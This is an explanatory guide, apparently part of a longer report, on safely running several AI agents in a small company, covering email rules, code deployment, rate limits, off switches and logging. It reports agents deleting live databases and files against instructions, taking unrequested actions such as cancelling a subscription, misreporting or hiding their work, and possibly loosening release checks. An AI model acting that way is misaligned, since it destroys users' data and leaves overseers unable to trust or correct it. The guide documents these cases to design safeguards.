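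This matters for the example company because a veterinary practice may be a limited company, a partnership or one self-employed vet, and the outreach agent can't tell which from an email address. Its tool could check the company register and hold messages to any practice it doesn't find there. The ICO also recommends keeping a "do not email" list of businesses that object, and checking new marketing lists against it.

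The EU's ePrivacy Directive, from which the British rules derive, also requires consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. It lets each member state decide how far to protect companies from such email, so the founder would need to check each country's rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. For a rented outreach agent, the provider is usually the vendor. A plain disclosure at the top of each message would probably be the simplest way to comply.

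### Who answers for a false statement

Renting an agent doesn't pass these duties to the vendor. In Britain, the ICO applies the email rules to anyone who instigates a marketing message as well as whoever sends it. Under the American law, more than one party can be liable for the same email.

A company that lets an agent write in its name should expect to be held responsible for what the agent writes, including false promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a chatbot on the airline's own website.

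The vendor may owe the company something in turn, depending on their contract. After the free-ticket test, SaaStr paid for the loss itself and found that some of the vendor's junior and mid-level staff tried to blame SaaStr. It remained unsettled whether SaaStr or the vendor's weak limits were at fault. Before the outreach agent sends its first email, the example company's founder should find out who would pay for an unauthorised offer.

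### One sending service for every agent

The company can prevent many of these failures by making every agent send messages through a single program that the company controls. Agents submit their messages to this program, and only the program has the credential for the email system. It runs the same checks on every message.

| Check | Rule in the example company | Effect on the cases above |
|---|---|---|
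| Sender address | Must be on a short list of permitted addresses | Would have stopped the brunch invitation |
| Suppression list | Looks up the person and the practice just before sending | Replaces separate copies with one list |
| Recent contact | Holds a message if another agent has written to the same practice within seven days | Could have caught two agents writing to one charity |
| Offers and dates | Discount codes must be valid and events must be in the future | Would have stopped the past event; might have missed a free ticket offered in plain words |
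| Large sends | Holds any campaign with more than 50 recipients until a person approves it | Would have caught the free-ticket test only if it was large enough |

The service has to check for recent contact and record the new message in a single step. Otherwise two agents can check the same practice at the same time, find no recent message and both write to it. Replies need to be exempt from the seven-day rule, because a vet who asks a question expects an answer. If the suppression list is unavailable, the service should hold marketing mail until the list is back.

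The hold on large sends should count recipients across a whole campaign, or an agent could avoid it by sending 1,000 separate emails. The approval screen should show the sender address, the number of recipients and several messages from different parts of the list. This check would still probably have missed most of AI Village's emails, because 300 attempts over two weeks is only about 21 a day, spread across four agents. A stricter rule would require a person to approve each list of strangers before an agent may write to anyone on it. That would take some of the founder's time every day, but reading a list of 100 names is much quicker than reading 100 emails.

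All of this works only if the agents have no other way to send messages. The engineer has to remove the agents' own email passwords and delete old senders from the domain's SPF and DKIM settings. She can then set DMARC to "reject", as Microsoft recommends, to ask email providers to refuse mail that fails the checks. An agent with an unrestricted web browser could still create a webmail account, as Willison noted, or fill in a contact form on a practice's website. Email controls don't cover social networks either. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids bots that send messages or add contacts, so the founder could lose her account if an outreach agent works through her profile.

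Rented agents are the hardest to integrate because some send messages only through their vendor's servers. The company then has to copy its suppression list to the vendor and collect a record of each message. If the list is copied once a day, an opt-out may take up to 24 hours to reach the agent. That is within the two days that Google and Yahoo expect, but the agent could send another unwanted email in the meantime.

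## What goes wrong when agents change and deploy code?

A company can reverse a faulty code change more easily than a sent email, because the repository keeps every earlier version, but it can't always undo what the code did while it was live, such as deleting records or skipping invoices. Errors are therefore easiest to fix before release, and errors in database changes are often the hardest to fix afterwards.

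### From an edit to the live product

Suppose an engineer in the example company asks the deployment agent to stop sending reminders for cancelled appointments. The agent changes the code so that reminders go out only for appointments with the status "confirmed". But some practices imported old calendars when they joined, and those appointments have no status, so their pet owners will no longer get reminders for them.

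| Stage | What happens | Why the error gets through | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent changes the code on a separate branch | The agent doesn't look for blank statuses | Delete the branch |
| Review | An engineer reads the proposed change, known as a pull request | The code looks correct unless she remembers the imported calendars | Reject it |
| Tests | Software runs the code on prepared cases | The agent wrote cases only for "confirmed" and "cancelled" | Correct the code |
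| Staging | An engineer tries the new version | The invented test data contains no imported calendars | Correct the code |
| Limited release | Twenty practices get the new version | None of them imported a calendar, or nobody misses the reminders | Restore the old version for twenty practices |
| Full release | Every practice gets the new version | No check remains | Restore the old version, although some owners have already missed appointments |

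The agent wrote both the code and the tests, so the same wrong assumption went into both. A test that someone else wrote might have exposed the assumption, as might staging data that had the same oddities as the real records, such as blank fields, but no real names or addresses.

Reviewers may also trust an agent's code too easily. Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* describes a 2026 survey of 200 technology managers at larger American companies. Ninety-four per cent rated AI-generated code above human code during review, and 62 per cent said their teams often trusted it enough to release it without checking every line. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026), such code tends to fail in unusual cases that a reviewer is unlikely to spot.

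### How often agent-written code fails

Studies of public repositories suggest that agents' changes fail about as often as people's, or less often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people. Within 90 days of merging, developers had reverted 11.5 per cent of people's changes, 6.1 per cent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 per cent of those by Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

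These rates are rough. Kraishan checked the file that each pull request had changed most for later commits described as reverts, and some of those reverts may have undone a different change. Most of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the matched human sample, and people may have given agents easier tasks. The data end in July 2025, so they don't cover current agents.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32 per cent less often than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found that agents introduced bugs at a rate similar to or lower than people's.

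Agents seem to do worse at maintenance. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes, which are edits that can stop other code from working, such as renaming a function it uses. The table gives the percentage of file changes with at least one potential break.

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89 | 7.74 |
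| Bug fixes | 2.69 | 5.32 |
| Making code faster | 4.12 | 0.90 |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72 | 4.36 |
| Chores, such as updating outside software that the product uses | 9.35 | 4.95 |

A deployment agent's work probably includes many chores, so these deserve closer review than their name suggests. The study covers only Python code, and some of the altered functions may have had no users. It also uses the same collection of pull requests as Kraishan's study, so the two aren't independent evidence.

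Approval alone is weak evidence that an agent's code is good. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents that projects had already merged. The fixes introduced new bugs less often than untidy code, but those bugs were often severe. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' edits to 945 build files, which control how software is assembled for release. Most files had no quality problems before or after the edits, but 66 gained new ones and 31 improved.

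Managers report worse problems than those found in the repository studies. In the New Relic survey, 82 per cent said their company had had at least one production failure linked to AI-generated code in the past six months, and 78 per cent reported more incidents over the past year. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, commissioned the survey, and the managers were reporting on their own companies.

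Both kinds of evidence could still be right. Two thirds of the managers said AI wrote or substantially rewrote 51 to 75 per cent of their weekly code, so many failures would involve AI code even if it were no worse than human code. Agents also let a company release more often. If it doubles its releases and each is 20 per cent less likely to fail, it will have 60 per cent more failures.

There is less evidence on specific outages. In *A spate of outages*, Marcus cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon held an engineering meeting after outages, some of which it linked to AI coding tools. This doesn't show how many outages the tools caused, or whether code written by people would have caused fewer.

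### Two changes that caused no error message

Two of the SaaStr incidents mentioned earlier are harder to detect than an outage. In one, brainstorming ideas ended up in the live scoring algorithm, and in the other, an unrequested check skipped a signed deal.

SaaStr found no record of the scoring decision in its chats with the model. The algorithm kept producing scores, and wrong scores are hard to tell from right ones. In the contract case, the new check did what its code specified, and the only symptom was a missing invoice. SaaStr calls this behaviour "model aggression", meaning that a model takes a step nobody asked for because it has judged that step to be correct. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer may not recognise it as a fault.

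Either change can mislead agents that weren't involved in it. When a customer signs a contract, SaaStr's marketing agent, 10K, normally marks the deal as won in Salesforce, adds any missing contacts, sends the invoice and starts payment reminders. If the process skips a deal, Salesforce may still list it as unsold. Agentforce, which writes to prospects sales staff never followed up with, could then send a sales pitch to someone who has already bought. SaaStr doesn't report that this happened.

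SaaStr also doesn't specify what the altered algorithm scored, but it describes giving its outreach agents leads that score too low to justify a salesperson's time. If the change affected those scores, the agents could have written to the wrong people even while following their instructions exactly.

The example company could catch a skipped contract with a short program that compares each day's signed contracts with its invoices and lists any contract that has no invoice. To check lead scoring, an engineer could keep 50 old leads whose correct order she knows and have the new code rank them before each release. If the order changes in a release that wasn't supposed to affect scoring, she would stop the release.

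These checks shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. During one 11-hour day of building, SaaStr's agent misreported its work four times in a single session. SaaStr now recommends independently checking the output after every change, and says checking takes longer than building.

### Four reports of lost data

The press covers lost databases far more than skipped invoices. None of the four cases below involves more than one agent, so they can't show how agents interfere with each other. They are more useful for showing which safeguards were missing.

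In July 2025 SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

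That separation protects only Replit users. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case based on a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma uses a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes before rebuilding. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated files that left out two of them. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other copies. There seems to be no outside confirmation of the incident.

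The September 2026 case also rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair some software using copies and to leave the live files alone. The test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files.

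TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the time as 103 seconds. The deletion also destroyed the file contents and history stored in the local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files, and the developer apparently had no copy on another server.

The October 2026 case may not have involved an agent's mistake. Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent had deleted an edited season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, first confirmed only a technical fault. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 later denied that an agent had acted on its own, and finally blamed human error at Mastiff, "not AI".

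Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* includes TV4's finding, but its headline still attributes the deletion to an agent. TV4's programme director said the backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. However, Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

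### Safeguards for an ordinary release

Staging and production need separate accounts if the deployment agent is to get a production key only for approved releases, as suggested earlier. If the agent in the Prisma case had had only a staging account, it could not have connected to the live database, even though it had the address.

Copies also need to be separate from the original files. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told the agent to work on copies, but the junctions connected those copies to the originals. If the agent had used an account that couldn't change the live folder, Windows would have blocked the deletion.

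The example company should keep a backup of its database in a second cloud account that none of its agents can log in to, and set the storage to block deletions for 30 days. PocketOS lost the backups it could see along with its database. With nightly backups, the company could still lose up to 24 hours of appointments, so a booking product probably needs hourly ones.

Once a month, an engineer should restore the latest backup to an empty database, count the records, look for the newest appointment and time the process. Otherwise the company may not find out that its backups don't work until it needs one. The restored copy contains real customer data, so the engineer has to keep it away from the agents on staging and delete it afterwards.

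In a canary release, a few users get the new version before everyone else. @IT's *「AIが書いたコードは人間より優秀」* (2026) lists this among the recommendations from New Relic's study, which apply to all code, whoever wrote it. Canary releases work less well for a small company because it has fewer users to reveal a fault.

Suppose the example company has 400 practices and picks 20 at random. If a fault affects 40 of the 400, the chance that the 20 include at least one affected practice is about 88 per cent. If the fault affects only four, the chance is about 19 per cent, and the company would need to pick about 175 at random to raise it to 90 per cent. The company should therefore choose the practices deliberately and include some with imported calendars and unusual settings.

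A canary release can also miss faults that appear only under particular conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a faulty fix that Microsoft released to its servers in July 2026. The servers locked up only under a certain type of load, so the fault stayed in production for over three months. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the resulting outage.

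**Automatic rollback.** Monitoring software compares the new version with the old one and restores the old one if, say, errors double within 15 minutes. The missing reminders would not trigger a rollback, because the code produces no errors. The company should also monitor results that customers care about, such as the share of appointments that get a reminder. This kind of rollback restores the code but doesn't recall sent messages or recover deleted data.

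The deployment agent can change any code in the repository, which may include the tests and the rollback settings. If a rule blocks a release, an agent trying to complete that release could loosen the rule. Software should therefore require an engineer to approve any edit to the tests or rollback settings.

### Changing the database in two stages

Restoring old code doesn't restore the data that the newer code deleted, and the old code may not work with the new database. A canary release also offers little protection if all the practices share one database, because a change to the database's structure affects them all at once.

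Suppose customer records have a "complaint" field that contains "yes" or "no". The support staff want a new field, "complaint status", with the options "none", "open" and "resolved". The outreach agent uses the old field to leave out customers with open complaints. On Monday morning it plans to write to 14 customers, two of whom have complained.

| Time | All in one change | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
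| Monday, 9:00 | The deployment agent adds the new field, copies the values, deletes the old field and releases code that uses the new one | The deployment agent adds the new field, copies the values and releases code that updates both fields |
| Monday, 9:30 | The outreach agent's tool can't find "complaint" and treats the missing answer as "no"; all 14 customers get an email | The tool reads "complaint" as before; 12 customers get an email |
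| Monday, 11:00 | An engineer restores the old code, but it needs the deleted field, so the support screen stops working | If the engineer finds a fault, she can restore the old code because the old field is still there |
| Tuesday | She rebuilds the old field | She switches the outreach agent's tool to the new field |
| Two weeks later | Nothing further | She confirms that nothing uses the old field, and the deployment agent deletes it |

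In the one-change version, the engineer can rebuild the old field because the new one contains the same information. If the deployment agent had deleted the field without copying it, only the backup would still have it. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would erase Monday's appointments, so she would have to restore the backup elsewhere and copy back just that field. The restored field would still be missing complaints customers made on Monday morning.

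The two-stage version can still cause problems. If the engineer restores the old code on Monday, that code updates only the old field, and she has to copy the values again before the next attempt. If the company rents the outreach agent, she may have to keep the old field until the vendor changes its tool. A mistake in the new code could also leave different values in the two fields, so a short program should compare them every day.

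The outreach agent's tool should also treat a missing field as an error and stop, because an unsent email does less harm than a sales pitch to an angry customer.

The deployment agent might still try to do everything in one step, since that looks more efficient. The company can prevent this by having a separate release program make all changes to the production database's structure. The program would add new fields automatically but hold any deletion or renaming until an engineer approves it. The agent's account must have no other way to make these changes.

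## What can rate limits, spending caps and off switches prevent?

An agent with permission to send email can send 20 messages or 20,000. Rate limits and spending caps restrict how much it can do before someone notices a mistake, and an off switch lets someone stop it afterwards. All three controls apply to useful and harmful actions alike.

### How a rate limit works

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, defines a common design for rate limits called the token bucket. Software keeps a store of permits for each agent. Each action uses one permit, new permits arrive at a steady rate, and the store never holds more than a fixed maximum. The textbook calls the permits tokens, but they are unrelated to a language model's tokens.

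If the store holds at most *b* permits and *r* new ones arrive each hour, an agent can take at most *b* + *rt* actions in *t* hours, because it starts with at most *b* permits and receives at most *rt* more.

Suppose each message the outreach agent sends uses one permit, and the agent has a store of 20 permits that refills at 10 an hour. If it gets stuck in a loop at 6 pm and nobody checks until 8 am, it can send at most 20 + 10 × 14 = 160 messages. Without the limit, at one message every five seconds, it would send about 10,000.

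The company also has to decide whether the software delays or rejects messages over the limit. If it delays them, the other 9,900 or so will keep going out at 10 an hour for about 41 days unless someone empties the queue. Rejecting them is safer for an agent that can get stuck in a loop.

A second, slower limit can reduce the damage further. The founder could also require each message to use a permit from a second store, which holds 40 permits and refills at 40 a day. That store allows at most 63 messages over 14 hours, and the agent can still answer 20 enquiries at once on a busy morning.

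### Sharing one allowance

Limits set separately for each agent can add up to more than a shared system accepts. If the customer database accepts 200 calls a day and the founder allows each of the three agents 100, together they can attempt 300. Companies sometimes set limits above capacity deliberately. Google's *Handling Overload* explains that the owner of a shared service relies on its customers not all reaching their limits at once. This is riskier with three agents in one company, because a product launch can make them all busy on the same morning.

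The table shows four ways to divide the 200 calls when the agents request 280. All the requests are waiting at 9 am, and those from the marketing agent arrived first.

| Arrangement | Marketing agent (wants 150) | Outreach agent (wants 30) | Deployment agent (wants 100) | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of 66 | 66 | 30 | 66 | 38 |
| Common queue, oldest request first | 150 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
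| Equal shares, with spare calls passed on | 85 | 30 | 85 | 0 |
| Priority to deployment, then outreach | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |

Giving each agent a fixed share of calls is simple and stops one agent from crowding out the others, but it wastes any calls an agent doesn't use. A common queue avoids this waste, but the marketing agent's bulk work can leave the deployment agent without enough calls to finish a release. *Queuing and Scheduling*, from the same textbook, describes priorities as the simplest way to mix urgent and bulk traffic, and fair sharing as perhaps more flexible.

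When there aren't enough calls left for every task, the company should prioritize work that stops or reverses harm, such as undoing a faulty release or recording an unsubscribe. Replies to customers should come next, because someone is waiting for them. Newsletters and messages to prospects can usually wait a day.

Priorities only sort requests that are already waiting. If the marketing agent uses all 200 calls by 10 am and a release fails at 11, the deployment agent has no calls left to fix it. The company could reserve 40 calls a day for urgent work. It should also cap urgent work, or a deployment agent stuck in a loop could keep the other two waiting indefinitely.

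Agents may also compete for access to the model they run on. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran 11 coding agents on one vendor API key, and three failed when their connections broke (*HiveMind*, 2026). The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

They then built HiveMind, a program that queues requests from all the agents before they reach the vendor. In most of their tests with 10 to 50 simulated agents, every agent failed without HiveMind, while at most 18 per cent failed with it. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so real agents may fail less often. With five agents, none failed with or without HiveMind, which suggests that the example company's three agents will rarely have this problem unless they start more agents.

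### How retries multiply

Software that gets an error often tries again. Suppose the outreach agent calls its email tool up to three times, the tool contacts the company's sending service up to three times per call, and the service contacts the email provider up to three times per request. If the provider is down, one message can lead to 27 attempts to reach it (3 × 3 × 3). Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example with four attempts at each of three layers, for a total of 64 attempts.

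Retries can also prolong the overload that caused them. In Google's example, a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Clients retry those 100 a second later, alongside 10,100 new requests, so 200 fail. A second after that, 300 fail.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. That layer should wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and add a random delay each time so that several agents don't all retry at the same moment. It should not retry errors that retrying can't fix, such as a misspelt address. Google also suggests capping the total number of retries with a retry budget, such as 60 a minute, but the example company could manage with far fewer.

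### Actions that happen twice

A retry can repeat an action that already succeeded. If the outreach agent's tool times out, the email may have failed or gone out, or it may still be on its way. Retrying an invoice or a software release after a timeout can likewise charge a customer twice or trigger a second release.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated email, billing and deployment services that were made to fail in specific ways. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of cases. When the first request was still on its way, so the check found nothing, they repeated the action in 56 per cent of cases. These percentages apply only after such a fault, so they don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary work.

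Li also proves that checking alone can't prevent every duplicate. A late request looks exactly like a failed one, so an agent that always resends failed requests will sometimes resend a late one. It can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long. In a test with delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16 per cent of cases.

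A request identifier prevents most duplicates. The service carries out the first request with a given identifier and returns the original result for any repeat. When every simulated service accepted identifiers, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the identifier off the first attempt or changed it on the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1".

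Software should therefore create the identifier. The example company's sending service could build one from the message's purpose, such as "practice 212, trial reminder 1". This would also stop two agents from sending the same reminder. The email provider has to accept identifiers too, because otherwise it will be unclear whether an email was sent when the sending service's own request times out.

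Hidden retries make duplicates more common. When Li added software that retried automatically without telling the agent, the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. Adding a check before each retry didn't always help. With the check, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help less often, and its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50 to 71 per cent. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of cases with a duplicate, so the company can't rely on their reports to find duplicates.

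### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that contacted the system up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

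Each agent had a reason to send requests often, since a slower one might miss the next free place. But when they all do this, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle the extra requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents took part or how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it's unclear how much useful work was lost.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, such as how often to ask, but says this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily their model cooperates. Two of its other experiments give reason for doubt. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all turned on each other at the same time, even though they could communicate. In another experiment, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two projects, although they could have discussed their choices.

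A queue with better rules would depend less on agents restraining themselves. It could give each job a numbered place and notify the agent when its turn comes, so the agent gains nothing by asking again. It could also limit each agent to one request a minute and reject the rest. Three agents could then get at most 2,520 requests accepted in 14 hours, apart from any initial burst.

### Spending caps

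A spending cap limits money instead of actions. An agent stuck in a loop that costs $2 a minute in model charges will spend $1,680 in 14 hours, but a $50 cap will stop it after 25 minutes. An alert that only emails the founder won't stop the agent while she is asleep.

HiveMind has a cap of this kind, measured in tokens. It warns an agent that has used 85 per cent of its budget, then saves the agent's state and stops it at 100 per cent. The warning matters because an agent that stops halfway through a database change may leave the database worse than it was. After a warning, the agent should finish its current step and start nothing new.

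An agent can still exceed its spending cap if the software learns the cost of a request only afterwards. Suppose an agent has spent $49 of its $50 and has five requests running that cost $3 each. It will spend $64 in total. To prevent this, the software can set aside the maximum cost of each request before sending it.

The incident that Agyemang and colleagues report first-hand involved little money. Their three failed agents had used about 135,000 tokens, which would cost about $2 at the input price they quote for Anthropic's Opus models. The 15 minutes they lost probably mattered more. They suggest that 20 to 50 agents running continuously could waste hundreds of dollars a day, but they base this on their simulated tests.

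For the example company, advertising spending may be a bigger risk than model charges. The marketing agent could set a $5,000 campaign budget with a single request that costs a few cents. A cap on model charges wouldn't prevent this, so the company also needs a limit on the advertising account or on the card that pays for it.

### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker is software that pauses an agent when too many of its requests fail. HiveMind's version pauses all requests when at least half of the recent ones have failed, waits ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. If the test request succeeds, the others resume.

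IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives an example of a stricter threshold, which stops traffic when more than 10 per cent of requests fail. It warns that the pause also blocks requests that would have succeeded, which can slow recovery.

Strict thresholds also cause false alarms when an agent makes few requests. Suppose 5 per cent of the outreach agent's requests normally fail, independently of each other, and the software pauses the agent when more than 10 per cent of a batch fails. It would pause the agent after about 7.5 per cent of normal batches of 20 requests. With batches of 100, that falls to about 1 per cent, but the agent makes five times as many requests before the software reacts.

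The domain-wide limit on spam reports also works as an automatic pause, but complaints arrive later than error messages, sometimes after the whole campaign has gone out. A person should decide when to restart after complaints, because a successful test request can show that a server works again but not that customers are no longer annoyed.

### An off switch that stops everything

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has started. Some agents can launch other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. Reid and colleagues warn that if someone stops only the main agent, its sub-agents may keep running without anyone knowing. The table shows what else could continue in the example company.

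| What may continue | Why | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | They run separately from the agent that launched them | Each agent passes the stop signal to its sub-agents |
| Scheduled jobs | A separate program starts them at set times | The switch disables them in that program |
| Queued messages | The sending service already has them | The switch freezes the queue |
| Advertisements | They run on the advertising platform | The switch or a person pauses the campaigns |
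| Requests already sent | Another company's system is processing them | Often nothing can, so someone has to check the results |

The off switch should cancel the agents' credentials first. A sub-agent that misses the stop signal can then do little harm, as long as the services it uses check credentials on every request. For a rented agent, the founder needs to know how to cancel the vendor's access to the company's systems, because the vendor's stop button may not cover everything in the table.

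Reid and colleagues also recommend a time limit for every sub-agent, so that a sub-agent nobody knows about eventually stops. The limit works best if the sub-agent inherits the time its parent has left, as Google recommends for requests between servers. If the deployment agent has an hour for a task and launches a sub-agent after 45 minutes, the sub-agent should get 15 minutes. If it got a full hour, it could run for 45 minutes after the task was supposed to end.

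If the sending service releases its frozen queue all at once when it restarts, customers may get expired offers. Someone should read or delete the queued messages before restarting it.

Google warns that rarely used code often fails when someone needs it. An engineer could test the off switch on staging each month by starting a sub-agent, scheduling a job and queuing a message to a test address, then using the switch and checking that all three stop. Everyone in the company should be able to use the switch, because the engineer who maintains the agents may be away.

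### When one action is too many

A rate limit can't stop a single destructive action. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with one request, within nine seconds, so an off switch would have been too slow as well. Limits also have to account for how much each action affects.

The token bucket can do this. In one version in the textbook, larger packets of data use more permits, and the company could likewise require one permit per recipient. The outreach agent's store never holds more than 20 permits, so a message to 1,000 people could not go out without a person's approval. If the agent split it into 1,000 separate messages, the last would go out after 98 hours, which gives someone time to notice.

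Deleted records and money need their own limits because they can't be sensibly converted into emails. A database can count how many records a deletion would affect before carrying it out, but a cloud provider might count a storage volume as one item even if it contains every record the company has. Correcting one price on the website is also a small edit, but it affects every new customer. The company should therefore require approval for some actions regardless of size, such as deleting storage and changing prices.

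Even a limit that takes size into account allows some harm. All 160 of the outreach agent's overnight messages could contain the same false promise.

### The cost of blocking useful work

Limits also stop work that the company wants done. If the product fails and the outreach agent has to warn 300 practices, a store of 20 permits that refills at 10 an hour would delay the last warning by 28 hours. An engineer should be able to raise the limit for an hour, after which it resets automatically.

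A tighter limit can do more harm than it prevents. Halving the outreach agent's refill rate to 5 an hour would reduce the worst case overnight from 160 messages to 90. If it also delayed five useful messages every night, and the agent got stuck once a year, the company would avoid 70 bad messages a year and delay 1,825 useful ones. The lower rate would be worthwhile only if a bad message did at least 26 times as much harm as a delay.

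The founder can't know these numbers in advance. She could record how much each agent does in a normal month and set its daily limit slightly above its busiest day. If an agent reaches its limit every week, she should find out why before raising the limit, since the agent may be repeating work.

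## What should a central log record, and what can it show?

After a wrong email or a failed release, the company has to find the cause before it can prevent a repeat. A central log is a single record of what every agent did, when, and on whose authority, and the agents have no control over it. It is most useful when its entries come from the systems the agents change, because the agents' own reports are often wrong or missing.

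### Why separate dashboards aren't enough

Suppose a vet who unsubscribed on Monday complains that she got Tuesday's newsletter. The outreach agent's screen shows that it recorded her request. The marketing agent's screen shows that it updated some labels on Monday and sent the newsletter to all subscribers on Tuesday. Both screens are accurate, but neither shows how she became a subscriber again.

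Comparing the two screens by hand may not help. The vendors may use different names for the same contact, and if both screens show times only to the minute, all of Monday's events are listed at 9:00 and their order is unclear. Neither screen shows what the other vendor's agent changed. Reid and colleagues describe this as a general problem with multi-agent systems, since the information needed to explain an event is spread across several agents and no single record holds all of it.

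### What each entry should contain

The table shows one useful log entry, for the moment when the marketing agent erased the vet's request.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 9:00:45 | What happened first? |
| Agent instance | Marketing agent, copy 1 | Which running copy of the agent acted? |
| Responsible person | The marketer | Who answers for this task? |
| Task identifier | M-31 | Which other entries belong to the same task? |
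| Input and its source | Version 7 of the contact, read at 9:00:00 | What information did the agent use? |
| Tool call | Save contact | What did it try to do? |
| Record before and after | Version 8, unsubscribed; version 9, subscribed | What changed? |
| Approval | None required | Did a person agree to this action? |
| Result | Saved | Did it work? |

The log has to link related tasks when work passes from one agent to another. In the text-reminders example, the deployment agent's work might be task D-12. The marketing agent's announcement is then task M-40, with D-12 recorded as its parent, and the outreach agent's promises have M-40 recorded as their parent. When the founder learns that the reminders are still on staging, she can search from D-12 to find the newsletter and all eleven prospects who need a correction. Software should attach the task identifiers, not the model, as with request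 identifiers.

Failures are easier to trace when the log includes the agents' inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems and used an AI agent to look for the cause of each. With full records, the AI agent identified the responsible agent in 66 per cent of cases and the exact step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs, those figures fell to 56 and 19 per cent.

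### Where the entries should come from

SaaStr's experience shows why a company can't build its log from agents' summaries. An agent misreported its work four times in one session, and sometimes staff got no report at all. 10K, the marketing agent, told staff that it was dropping a creative tool called Reve. It also ended the company's seven-year subscription to Notion, but staff learned this from an automated Notion email pointing out that they hadn't logged in. According to SaaStr, the only difference was that one workflow happened to have reporting set up and the other didn't.

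The log should therefore take its facts from the systems the agents act on. It can collect changes from the database, messages from the sending service, merges from the repository and commands from the cloud account. These systems can record an action whether or not the agent mentions it. At SaaStr, such a record would probably have shown the scoring algorithm change that did not appear in the chats.

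These systems don't have the text the model received, so the harness has to supply it. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their models to copy every request and response, without modifying the agents. The example company's engineers could do the same for the deployment agent, but for the two rented agents they depend on what the vendors export. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping too, although Reid and colleagues warn that it may not match what the agent then does.

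No agent should be able to edit the log. In Anthropic's migration test, some agents hid their actions. An agent could also delete log files by accident while freeing up disk space. The deployment agent controls the company's main cloud account, so the log belongs in a second account, like the backups. The database and the other systems can each hold a key that lets them add entries but not change or delete them.

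### Tracing the lost unsubscribe

An engineer can use such a log to investigate the vet's complaint. These are the shortened entries for her contact record and the newsletter.

| Line | Time | Source and task | Action | Contact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, 9:00:00 | Marketing agent, M-31 | Reads the contact; the marketer has asked it to label ended trials | Version 7: subscribed, "trial" |
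| 2 | Monday, 9:00:15 | Outreach agent, O-58 | Receives the vet's email asking for no more messages | Not involved |
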